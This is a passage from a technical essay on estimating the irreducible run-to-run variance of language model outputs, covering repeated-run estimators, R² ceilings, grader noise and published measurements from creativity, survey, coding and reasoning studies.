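The terms measure sampling randomness, missing information and the limits of the forecasters in G. Suppose a forecaster sees the prompts of the refusal example only in encrypted form and cannot break the cipher. The encrypted text still determines the prompt, so no information is missing and the floor remains 0.165. But the forecaster can do no better than predict 0.65 every time, which gives an error of 0.2275. The third term accounts for the entire difference of 0.0625.

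If someone decrypts the prompts, the same forecaster can reach 0.165, although the decrypted text is only a function of the encrypted text. Xu and colleagues use an encryption example to argue that computation can create usable information. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the rule that no function of X can carry more information about Y than X does. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the rule applies to ordinary information but not to usable information.

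Activations can help a forecaster in the same way. A simple formula fitted to them may predict a refusal that a similar formula could not predict from the raw text, because the network has already done most of the interpretation. This benefit is not guaranteed, since an internal representation can contain much information about a target in a form too complicated for a simple predictor to use, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

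Xu and colleagues leave the choice of V open, whereas Finzi and colleagues limit running time directly. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit. That total is the length of the program, which they call epiplexity, plus the information the program leaves unexplained, which they call time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can learn. The output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity. In a chaotic system, by contrast, an observer who cannot predict the exact state far ahead can still learn how often different states occur. Similarly, a language model may refuse each kind of prompt at a stable rate that a forecaster can learn, even when the forecaster cannot predict the exact text.

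Usable information is also easier to estimate than ordinary information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for sets of forecasters that are not too complex, the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. But the estimate applies only to the chosen set of forecasters. Like the R² of a fitted model, the error of the best forecaster in that set limits the floor from one side only, in this case from above. Stronger forecasters can lower this upper limit but cannot show how much further it could fall. Repeated runs of the same input can show this, because they measure the sampling randomness without any forecaster.

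## Measuring the floor by repeating runs

When a model runs the same prompt twice under the same settings, the observables are the same both times, so any difference between the two scores comes from the conditional variance. This makes it possible to estimate the floor without a forecaster and without knowing any conditional mean. The steps are:

1. Draw N prompts at random from the population that the forecasts will cover.
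2. Fix the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and all other settings.
3. Run each prompt n times (at least twice), each time in a new conversation and with a new random seed.
4. For each prompt, add up the squared distances of its n scores from their average and divide by n − 1. This is the prompt's sample variance.
5. Average the N sample variances.

To see why the result is right on average, suppose we run a prompt with conditional mean m and conditional variance v twice. The sample variance of the two scores is half their squared difference, (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2. If we write the scores as m + e₁ and m + e₂, m cancels, which leaves (e₁² − 2e₁e₂ + e₂²)/2. Each squared deviation averages v, and the product e₁e₂ averages zero because the runs are independent, so the sample variance averages v. The same holds for any larger n. Since the prompts are a random draw from the population,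 the average of their sample variances is an unbiased estimate of E[Var(Y|X)], where X is the full prompt and the settings.

Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would make the estimate too low, because the scores lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The estimate would average half the floor with two runs per prompt and four-fifths with five. Adding more prompts would not remove the bias, since it is the same for every prompt.

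For a yes-or-no target, the sample variance is n/(n − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that gave a yes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used this formula to test 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each. A prompt that the model refuses in three runs out of five has a sample variance of 5/4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.3, although no yes-or-no target can have a true variance above 0.25. Such values should stay in the average because they offset prompts that happened to get five identical answers even though their true variance is above zero.

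The floor can also be estimated by computing the model's average score on each complete pass through the prompts and multiplying the variance of these averages by N. This estimate is also right on average, but it is far less precise than the per-question method. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-flip answers each, this estimate's sampling variance was about 500 times that of the per-question method.

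### Repeating only what the forecaster sees

Because the procedure holds the whole prompt fixed, it understates the floor for a forecaster who sees only part of the prompt. We can measure that higher floor by holding fixed only what the forecaster sees and redrawing everything else for each run. In the earlier example of a forecaster who knows only the topic, we would draw two prompts on the same topic, run each once, and take half the squared difference between the two results. Averaged over topics, this gives the floor of 0.205, whereas repeating identical prompts gives 0.165.

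Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, reworded each request by translating it through a series of languages and back into English. They then split the variance of the responses into parts due to the user's intent, the wording, and the randomness that remains for a fixed prompt. The last two parts together limit how well someone can predict the responses if they know what a user wants but not how the user will phrase it. Translation may not vary the wording as much as real users do, or in the same ways, so this estimate applies to them only roughly.

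### An example with four prompts

Suppose a grader scores a model's replies from 0 to 10, and each of four prompts gets two runs:

| Prompt | First run | Second run | Mean | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The estimated floor is the average of the last column, 3.

Estimating the ceiling on R² also requires the between-prompt variance. The four means have a sample variance of 3.67, which is too high because each mean still includes some randomness from its two runs. On average, the variance of the means is the between-prompt variance plus the floor divided by n. Subtracting 3/2 leaves a between-prompt variance of 2.17, so the estimated ceiling is 2.17/(2.17 + 3), or about 0.42. Without the correction, it would be 3.67/(3.67 + 3) = 0.55.

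Four prompts are far too few in practice. If we leave out prompt C, the estimated floor falls from 3 to 1.33 and the ceiling rises from 0.42 to 0.71.

The correction is needed however many prompts there are. Wang compared pairs of models on a mathematics test with five runs per question, and estimated how much the gap between the two models truly varied from question to question. Without the correction, the estimate was typically off by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the true variation between questions was much smaller than the variation between runs. In such cases the corrected variance can be negative, which usually means the ceiling is near zero or there are too few prompts.

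### The correlation between two runs

The ceiling can also be read from a correlation. Give every prompt two runs and correlate the first scores with the second scores across prompts. The two runs of a prompt share its conditional mean, and their deviations from it are independent, so their covariance is Var(E[Y|X]). Each run has variance Var(Y). The correlation is therefore

Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

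which is the ceiling on R². Statisticians call this quantity the intraclass correlation when they estimate it from variances, as in the four-prompt example. In computer simulation, a method known as pick-freeze uses the same idea: it keeps some inputs, redraws the others and compares the two outputs. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) builds unbiased estimators in this way.

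The highest possible correlation between a forecast and a single run is the square root of the ceiling. The best forecast is the conditional mean, and its correlation with a run is the standard deviation of E[Y|X] divided by that of Y. With a ceiling of 0.42, this is about 0.65. It is higher than the correlation between two runs because a second run adds its own noise, which the conditional mean averages out. Someone who mistook 0.42 for the highest possible correlation would wrongly conclude that no forecaster could reach 0.6.

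With few prompts, the ordinary correlation formula is unreliable. In the four-prompt example it gives 0.30, but swapping the two scores of prompt C changes the result to 0.88, even though the order of the runs is arbitrary. The estimate from variances ignores that order, so it is 0.42 in both cases. With hundreds of prompts, the two methods nearly agree.

### How biased the common estimators are

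Neuroscientists use the same methods when they predict brain activity from what a person sees or hears. They present each image or film several times and estimate a "noise ceiling", the highest correlation that any model could reach with the recorded responses. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz et al., 2026) derives formulas for four common estimators and compares them with simulations and three sets of recordings. In one set, a participant saw the same 100 images 12 times, and in another, 16 people watched the same television episode.

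The accuracy of the estimates depended mainly on whether the repetitions were truly alike. If they were, and there were enough images, an estimator that subtracts the noise as in the four-prompt example had no systematic error. It estimates the ceiling for predicting the average of the repetitions. Two other methods estimate the ceiling for predicting a single repetition. The first correlates each repetition with the average of the others, which gives too low a value because that average is still noisy. The second includes the repetition in the average, which usually gives too high a value because the repetition is partly correlated with itself. Both errors shrink as repetitions are added.

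When the repetitions differed, for example because they came from different people, all four estimators underestimated the ceiling. For the noise-subtracting method and a related one, the shortfall shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions. For the other two, part of it remained however many repetitions there were. These errors could be measured only in simulations, because nobody knows the true ceiling of a real recording.

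Maier and colleagues also found that estimates can be too high. The noise-subtracting estimator tends to overestimate when the signal is weak and there are few images, because researchers replace negative estimates with zero, which removes low errors but keeps high ones. Noise shared across repetitions makes every estimator too high, since it looks like a response to the image.

Repeated runs of a language model under fixed settings should come closer to the ideal case than brain recordings do, because a model in a new conversation does not tire or remember the previous run. But if the runs mix several system prompts or model versions, the estimated ceiling will be too low for a forecaster who knows which one applies. An average of estimated ceilings over many models or targets should include the negative values.

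### More prompts or more runs

For a fixed total number of runs, it is usually best to have many prompts with a few runs each. The conditional variance differs between prompts, and only more prompts can average out those differences. Let V be the conditional variance of a randomly drawn prompt. If the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, the sampling variance of the estimated floor is

(1/N) × (Var(V) + 2E[V²]/(n − 1))

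More runs per prompt reduce only the second term. For a fixed total number of runs, N × n, the best number of runs per prompt is 3 if the standard deviation of V equals its mean, and about 4 if the standard deviation is half the mean.

The ceiling behaves similarly. Suppose its true value is 0.42 and we can afford 400 runs. By a standard approximation for bell-shaped data, the standard error of the estimate is

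- 0.058 with 200 prompts run twice
- 0.054 with 100 prompts run four times
- 0.087 with 20 prompts run 20 times.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on their programming problems by estimating the ceiling from half of the problems and comparing it with the value for the other half. With two or three runs per problem, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, so most of the error came from the choice of problems.

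The best split depends on quantities that are unknown in advance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) shows that, for the uncorrected variance of the means, the best split depends on the share of variance explained, which is the ceiling itself. A small pilot study gives a first estimate and is safer than borrowing a value from another test, since published ceilings for language models range from about 0.3 to 0.98.

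Several published rules recommend many more runs, but they have other aims or use an uncorrected formula:

- Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimated ceilings kept falling until then. On the easiest questions of GAIA, a test for models that use tools, GPT-4o's ceiling fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. But their formula uses the raw variance of the task means. If we start from the value at 64 runs, the missing correction alone predicts 0.64 at two runs, so it accounts for nearly all of the fall. On the hardest questions it predicts 0.48, somewhat more than the 0.43 they report.
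- *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) recommends about 50 runs per image, after running one image 5,000 times. The aim there is a stable average score for each image. The error of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so the curve flattens gradually and has no natural stopping point.
- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) chooses the number of runs so that the average score of each agent set-up has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of the variance of those averages reflects real differences. If r is the ceiling for a single run, this takes 4(1 − r)/r runs. For the four-prompt example that is 5.5, so six runs.

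If the aim is a precise average score over all prompts, cost matters too. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per prompt as

√(floor × cost of a prompt / (between-prompt variance × cost of a run))

If a new prompt costs ten times as much as a run, the variances from the four-prompt example give an optimum of 3.7 runs per prompt for estimating the average score. If new prompts cost nothing, one run per prompt is best for that purpose, but it gives no estimate of the floor.

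### Confidence intervals

The standard error of the estimated floor is the standard deviation of the prompts' sample variances, divided by √N. In the four-prompt example, the estimate is 3 and its standard error is 3.46/2 = 1.73.

The ceiling is a ratio, so a bootstrap is more convenient. Each repetition draws N prompts from the sample with replacement, keeps all the runs of each prompt, and recomputes the ceiling. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results is an approximate 95 percent interval. Zhou and colleagues used this method to estimate a floor of 0.055 for GPT-4.1, with an interval from 0.033 to 0.077. Even with 99 problems and five runs of each, the floor was uncertain by about 40 percent in either direction.

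More prompts and runs narrow the interval considerably. For Gemini 3 Flash, Zhou and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.59, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.71. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used 340 simulated survey respondents with ten runs each and gives a ceiling of 0.60 for one model and question, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.64.

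Two variants of the bootstrap can mislead. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering design, resamples the tasks and then the three runs within each task. This is reasonable for an average score, but it would bias an estimate of the floor downward. With two runs per prompt, the second step would draw the same run twice half the time, and those pairs would show no variance. Other tests compute intervals by resampling only the runs and keeping the prompts fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

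### Caches, updates and failed runs

Some software stores replies and returns the stored copy when it receives the same request again. If this happens for one prompt in five, a two-run estimate of the floor will be about 20 percent too low. Long replies that match word for word at a high temperature suggest stored copies. Many services also store the processed prompt to save computation, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the software still draws new tokens for every reply.

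An update to the model during data collection can distort either component. Suppose it raises every score by 2 points. If all the first runs come before the update and all the second runs after it, half the squared difference grows by 2²/2 = 2 on average, and a true floor of 3 will look like 5. If each prompt's runs are done together and the update comes halfway through the list of prompts, the shift adds to the between-prompt variance instead, making the ceiling too high. Keeping each prompt's runs close together in time therefore protects the floor but not the ceiling, and it makes cached replies more likely. Running a few prompts at both the start and the end of data collection helps reveal an update. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests in batches and did not know what order the providers processed them in, so they could not rule out such drift.

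Repeating runs also requires a rule for scoring the ones that fail. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and errors as wrong answers, so their within-prompt variance includes variation caused by an unreliable service. That is right for forecasting whether a user will get a correct answer, but not for forecasting what the model would have written.

### Separating the grader's noise from the model's

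If a person or another language model scores the outputs, the same output may get different grades on different occasions, and the procedure will count this variation as the model's. Let G be the grade. The law of total variance, applied among runs of the same prompt, gives

Var(G|X) = E[Var(G|output) | X] + Var(E[G|output] | X)

The first term is the grader's noise, and the second is the variation from real differences between outputs. If the grader scores each output twice, independently, half the squared difference between the scores estimates the first term, just as for two runs. If this estimate averages 1 in the four-prompt example, the grader accounts for 1 of the estimated floor of 3 and the model for 2. The ceiling for predicting a noise-free grade is then 2.17/(2.17 + 2) = 0.52 instead of 0.42.

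A forecaster should subtract the grader's noise when predicting the quality of the output, but not when predicting the grade itself, because the grade varies with both the output and the grader. A developer forecasting a published test score, for example, is predicting the grade.

Having one judge grade every reply twice does not reveal errors that the judge makes every time, or how its grades differ from those of other judges. Messing had three language models judge 141 replies for safety. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7 percent.

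Published estimates rarely separate out the grader's noise. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model as the grader and expected its noise to be small, but did not check. Even automatic tests can be noisy, because identical programs can finish within a time limit on one run and exceed it on another. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 7.3 percent of runs failed by exceeding a time limit.

### Estimating the floor without repeated runs

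Records of past use often contain each prompt only once, so we can't compare repeated runs. A forecaster's error on held-out cases, which it did not learn from, can still provide an upper limit on the floor. If we try many forecasters and keep the one with the lowest held-out error, that error will be slightly too low, so we should measure it again on new cases.

Another approach compares similar prompts. For two different prompts with one run each, half the squared difference between the scores averages

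(v₁ + v₂)/2 + (m₁ − m₂)²/2

where v₁ and v₂ are the conditional variances and m₁ and m₂ the conditional means. Repeating the same prompt makes the second term zero. If the conditional mean changes smoothly, choosing close neighbours makes it small. *Estimating nonlinear regression errors without doing regression* (2014) lets the distance between neighbours shrink towards zero and relies on the function being continuous. Tong, Ma and Wang (2013), in *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function*, fit a straight line to the squared differences as a function of squared distance, and extend it to distance zero.

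Other methods estimate the conditional mean first and then average the squared errors among neighbours. *Conditional Mean and Variance Estimation via k-NN Algorithm with Automated Variance Selection* (2024) uses separate data for these two steps. Its variance estimate approaches the true variance as the data grow, if its estimate of the mean also approaches the true mean. *Effect of mean on variance function estimation in nonparametric regression* (2008) advises against estimating the mean first when the mean is not smooth, even with the best available estimate. When the mean is very smooth, the approach works slightly better than using differences between neighbours.

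The smoothness assumption is doubtful for prompts. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" differ by a few characters, but a model may well treat them differently. Such gaps between conditional means increase the squared differences, so a simple average over neighbours tends to overestimate the floor.

Without some assumption of this kind, running each prompt once cannot distinguish noise from a very irregular function. For example, the two earlier models each refuse 65 percent of prompts, but the first refuses by chance and has a floor of 0.2275, while the second follows a fixed rule and has a floor of 0. If that rule is irregular enough to look random, and every prompt appears once, the two models' records look the same. A second run of each prompt would distinguish them, because the first model would change its answer on about 45 percent of prompts and the second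 on none.

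## How large the floor has been found to be

Researchers have used repeated runs to measure within-prompt variance for creativity scores, survey answers and test results. Its share of the total variance ranges from about 4 percent to more than three quarters. The range is wide partly because the targets differ, and partly because the studies use different mixes of prompts and include different sources of variation in the total.

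### Two targets from the same replies

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, a standard test of creativity. They worded the task in ten ways. Some prompts added an example, a list of things to avoid or a highly creative persona, while others only changed the phrasing or added typos. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at its provider's default settings. Software counted the ideas in each reply and rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5. The reply's score was the average of these ratings.

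| Source of variance | Share for originality | Share for number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

These are shares of the variance across all 12 models together. For a forecast of a single known model, the total should exclude the first row, because differences between models are no longer a source of variance. Repeated runs then account for about 18 percent of the remaining variance in originality and 69 percent in the number of ideas. The floor does not change, but the average ceiling on R² falls from 0.89 to 0.82 for originality and from 0.66 to 0.31 for the number of ideas.

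Even these figures average over very different models. The next table gives results for four of them, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Haase and colleagues list for each model and prompt. The standard deviation is the square root of the floor, and each share is a fraction of that model's own variance over the ten prompts.

| Model | Ideas: standard deviation between runs | Ideas: share of variance | Originality: standard deviation between runs | Originality: share of variance |
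|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 108 | 77% | 0.07 | 8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 32 | 22% | 0.05 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.2 | 37% | 0.10 | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.8 | 60% | 0.12 | 61% |

GPT 5.1 accounts for about 61 percent of the within-prompt variance in the number of ideas across all 12 models. On the plainest prompt, it listed 216 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 132. GPT 5.2 listed about as many ideas overall, but its ceiling is 0.78, compared with 0.23 for GPT 5.1. A ceiling measured on one version of a model may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

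Mistral Nemo has the smallest standard deviation for ideas but the second-largest share. It lists about 11 ideas whatever the prompt, so a forecaster has little between-prompt variance to explain. A forecaster who always predicted 11 would have a low R² but rarely be far off.

Originality scores vary little between runs of the two GPT models, probably in part because each score is an average over about 150 ideas, which smooths out much of the randomness in individual ideas.

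The choice of prompt can also raise one floor while lowering the other. Compared with the plainest prompt, the creative persona increased the spread of originality between runs for ten of the twelve models but reduced the spread in the number of ideas for eleven. Haase and colleagues conclude that better prompts often make a model less predictable, but their figures support this only for originality.

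All ten prompts ask for the same thing. A mix of unrelated requests would probably have more between-prompt variance, so variance across repeated runs of a prompt would make up a smaller share of the total. Haase and colleagues note that the within-prompt variance they measured may include effects of server load and unannounced model updates, as well as sampling.

### Other targets and other denominators

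Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, found a much smaller share in a finance survey. They told GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They sent each of 6,075 prompts three times. Differences between prompts accounted for about 96 percent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between repeated calls with the same prompt accounted for only 4 percent.

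One model gave all the answers, so this total includes no differences between models. It includes differences between 93 quarters from 2002 to 2025, when the economic outlook changed a great deal. Many prompts also listed the executive's own earlier answers, which the model was instructed to follow closely. Both the range of quarters and the earlier answers increase the differences between prompts.

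The ceiling would probably be lower for executives answering for the first time. Within a given quarter, the model's answers for these newcomers were about 25% as spread out as their real answers, compared with 90% for executives with a history. If the model's answers vary about as much between repeated calls for newcomers as for everyone else, that variation must make up a larger share of the variance in the model's answers for newcomers within a quarter.

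The reported shares imply a floor of about 11, so even the best forecaster of a single call would have a typical error of about 3.4 points. Graham and colleagues also report that the standard deviation between calls averaged 2.22 points. Squaring this average gives 4.9, less than half the floor, because prompts with a large spread count for more in an average of variances than in an average of standard deviations.

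Zhou and colleagues measured whether programs written by models passed their tests, and calculated the variance separately for each model over the same 99 programming problems. A median of 74 percent of the variance was between problems, which leaves 26 percent between runs on the same problem. The median excludes two of the 16 models because their settings were inconsistent or could not be controlled. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in tests that sample many programs, so the floor may be higher at those temperatures.

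The *Brittlebench* figure is a share of one model's variance in correctness over all questions and wordings, and it includes the effect of wording. The share is roughly half for most openly available models. For the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, Romanou and colleagues put it at more than about 25 percent of a smaller total variance. They ran Claude at temperature 0, so sampling should contribute little to its share.

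The *Brittlebench* share also depends on the test. It was over half on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On four other multiple-choice tests, differences between questions accounted for most of the variance. The kind of alteration matters too, since typos lowered most models' accuracy much more than paraphrases did. The floor might therefore be considerably lower for a population of careful writers.

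Research on cultural values has produced a ratio that resembles these shares but is not one of them. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over ten random seeds to the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions. They then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs for which they could compute it.

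When the ratio is 1, noise can make up only a third of the variance, rather than half or all of it. Suppose the two standard deviations in the numerator are 0.5 each and the one in the denominator is 1. If the sources are independent, the noise has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is a third of the total of 1.5. The ratio also compares different models answering the same question. It helps to judge whether the models' positions can be told apart, but it does not limit how accurately one can forecast a single model's answers across questions.

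The variation between seeds alone is a closer measure of the floor. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer with all ten seeds on eight of the ten questions. At the other extreme, the Arabic-language model AceGPT-7B had a standard deviation of 4.67 when it rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, though only five of its ten replies were usable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows no variation between seeds, but Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at deterministic settings, so this isn't evidence that it is stable in ordinary use. Its answers did change with the wording. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it answered 25 of 29 alternative wordings differently from the reference wording.

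### Longer reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering make more random draws, which gives their runs more chances to diverge. But a model can also correct a mistake as it reasons, so longer reasoning could raise or lower the floor.

*The Hot Mess of AI* examines this with reasoning models from summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks include GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, in which a model uses tools to repair real software. Other questions test attitudes relevant to safety, such as how the model responds to being disconnected.

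The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model. The squared bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and the variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over questions. On GPQA and MMLU, each run also had different worked examples in its prompt, so the variance there includes the effect of changing the input as well as the effect of sampling.

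A single software test shows how this measure relates to the floor. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model's program passes with probability p. The correct outcome is always 1, so

- the total error is 1 − p
- the squared bias is (1 − p)²
- the variance is p(1 − p)
- the variance share of the error is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance share also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the variance, which is the floor for anyone forecasting whether the program will pass, falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The model's results become easier to predict even though its errors become less consistent. A rising variance share therefore does not by itself show that the floor has risen.

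The paper's most consistent finding is that the variance's share of the total error was larger on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. The variance itself equals this share multiplied by the total error, so it also depends on how large the error was. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was lower where reasoning was longer, so the total error was probably higher there too. If so, the variance was also higher.

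The open-ended safety questions give more direct evidence. They have no single correct answer, so the researchers converted each answer into a numerical vector that represents its meaning and measured the variance of the vectors. This variance also rose as the reasoning got longer.

Hard questions may cause both long reasoning and varied answers. To reduce this problem, the researchers split the runs of each question at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had a clearly larger variance share but about the same average score. This suggests that longer runs have a larger variance even when the question is held fixed. It doesn't establish that length is the cause, since a run that has gone wrong may take longer to finish. A forecaster who must predict before the run begins also doesn't know which half it will fall into.

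Changing the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, is closer to a test of cause and effect. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. In those models, the error and the variance's share of it both fell, so the variance itself fell. Long reasoning seems to be a sign that answers will vary, but allowing a model to reason more may lower the floor for correctness.

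Other targets may behave differently. Haase and colleagues included Qwen 3 235B with and without reasoning. By their figures, the within-prompt variance of originality was roughly 40 percent higher in the reasoning version, while the variance of the number of ideas was about 8 percent lower. The higher variance in originality may have little to do with reasoning itself, because the reasoning version listed 30 ideas on average instead of 48, and an average over fewer ideas is less stable.

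### More capable models

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU. The variance share of the error fell with size on easy questions and rose somewhat on the hardest, though the researchers describe that last trend as noisy. According to the blog post accompanying *The Hot Mess of AI*, bias and variance both fall as models get larger. The variance share rose where it did because bias fell faster than variance. The larger models therefore had a lower floor on the error in predicting whether they would answer correctly on a fixed test.

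In another of the paper's experiments, small models were trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Here too, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The experiment isolates the effect of size well, but the task is very unlike anything a deployed language model does.

Zhou and colleagues' programming results allow a comparison across a wider range of ability:

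| Model | Runs passed | Within-problem variance (the floor) | Between-problem variance | Floor as a share of the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 0.068 | 0.184 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 0.163 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.077 | 34% |

Within-problem variance is a larger share of the total for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for DeepSeek-V3.2, but it is smaller in absolute terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes most problems, so its total variance is less than half that of DeepSeek-V3.2. With only 99 problems, the two models' confidence intervals overlap, and their order could be different on another set of problems.

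The variance of a pass-or-fail result is highest when the chance of passing is one half. Weak models that always fail a problem and strong models that always pass it are both predictable. As models improve on a fixed test, the floor should therefore rise while many problems go from never solved to sometimes solved, then fall once most are reliably solved. A harder test can then raise it again. Whether more capable models have a higher floor therefore depends on whether the tasks also get harder.

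These studies used models older than today's strongest, and tasks that take an agent hours or days leave far more room for runs to diverge than a multiple-choice question does. Neither the size of these floors nor their trend necessarily applies to such tasks.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics argue that *The Hot Mess of AI* overstates its case because its summary stresses the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, while in most of the experiments incoherence fell or did not change as models grew. The researchers reply that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence or size in two of their three main comparisons.

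One of those two is the step-by-step algorithm experiment, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. Neither measures how much a deployed language model's answers vary from run to run, so the reply gives a forecaster little reason to expect a higher floor from larger models.

The critics' other main objection is to the word "incoherent", which ordinarily describes an agent that works against itself or cannot hold to a plan. Under the paper's definition, a model that is almost always right can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. Critics add that a high incoherence score is therefore little reassurance that a powerful system will not pursue harmful goals.

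The researchers accept the example of the broken model. They say they set out to measure what errors consist of, not how often they occur or how well a model keeps to a plan. They also concede that the word caused confusion and that parts of the original blog post were careless. They have since revised the post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". They still consider the paper relevant to safety, because they think that a system whose failures vary from run to run is less likely to pursue one unintended goal consistently, and that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

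One commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can also be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must be unpredictable should choose each move with probability one third. The floor for predicting whether this player will choose rock is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22, however skilled the player is.

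## Judging a forecaster against the floor

A forecaster's average squared error on cases it did not learn from estimates the floor plus the excess error. Subtracting an estimate of the floor gives an estimate of the excess, the only part that a better forecaster could remove.

### Splitting the error

Repeated runs make the subtraction easy. Suppose we run each held-out prompt twice, with scores Y₁ and Y₂, and the forecaster predicts g for that prompt. The forecaster's average squared error on the prompt is ((Y₁ − g)² + (Y₂ − g)²)/2, and the estimated conditional variance is (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2. The difference between them simplifies to

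(Y₁ − g)(Y₂ − g)

The average of this product over prompts is an unbiased estimate of the excess error. Each factor is the same gap between the conditional mean and the forecast, plus a random deviation. The deviations average zero and are independent between the two runs, so on average they add nothing to the product.

In the earlier example, four prompts had scores of 6 and 8, 3 and 3, 9 and 5, and 4 and 6. If a forecaster predicts 5, 5, 6 and 5, the mean squared error is 3.75. The estimated floor is 3, which leaves an excess of 0.75. Multiplying the two errors on each prompt gives 3, 4, −3 and −1, which also average 0.75. The true excess cannot be negative but a single product can, so a useful estimate needs many prompts.

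It often helps to divide a forecaster's R² by the ceiling, the highest R² possible from the prompt. The forecaster who predicts refusal with probability 0.8 for flagrant requests and 0.5 for borderline ones has an R² of 0.23. The ceiling is 0.27, so this forecaster reaches 84 percent of it.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) apply the same split to forecasts of people's lives in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, and call the excess "learning error". They point out that "more data" can mean more cases, more features of each case, or both. Adding cases reduces the learning error but leaves the floor unchanged. Adding features can lower the floor but may increase the learning error, because the forecaster must then learn the average outcome for many more combinations of features. If both are added, the total error can rise or fall, depending on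 whether there are enough new cases to learn about the new features.

If a forecaster's error is well above the floor, more training cases or a better forecaster could reduce it. To choose between them, we can retrain the forecaster on half of the cases. If the error rises substantially, more cases will probably help. If it hardly changes, the forecaster probably cannot represent the pattern and needs a different design. When the error is already close to the floor, neither change will reduce it much. The remaining options are to add observables, such as the system prompt, or to change the target, for example from the wording of a reply to the tool call it leads to.

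Splitting error into the floor and the excess above it is more informative when we do it separately for each kind of case, as *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* does for groups of patients. Suppose a forecaster has an error of 0.24 on borderline requests and 0.15 on flagrant ones. If the floors are 0.24 and 0.09 respectively, all of the excess is on the flagrant requests, even though the forecaster's error is higher on the borderline ones.

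### When a low R² is close to the best possible

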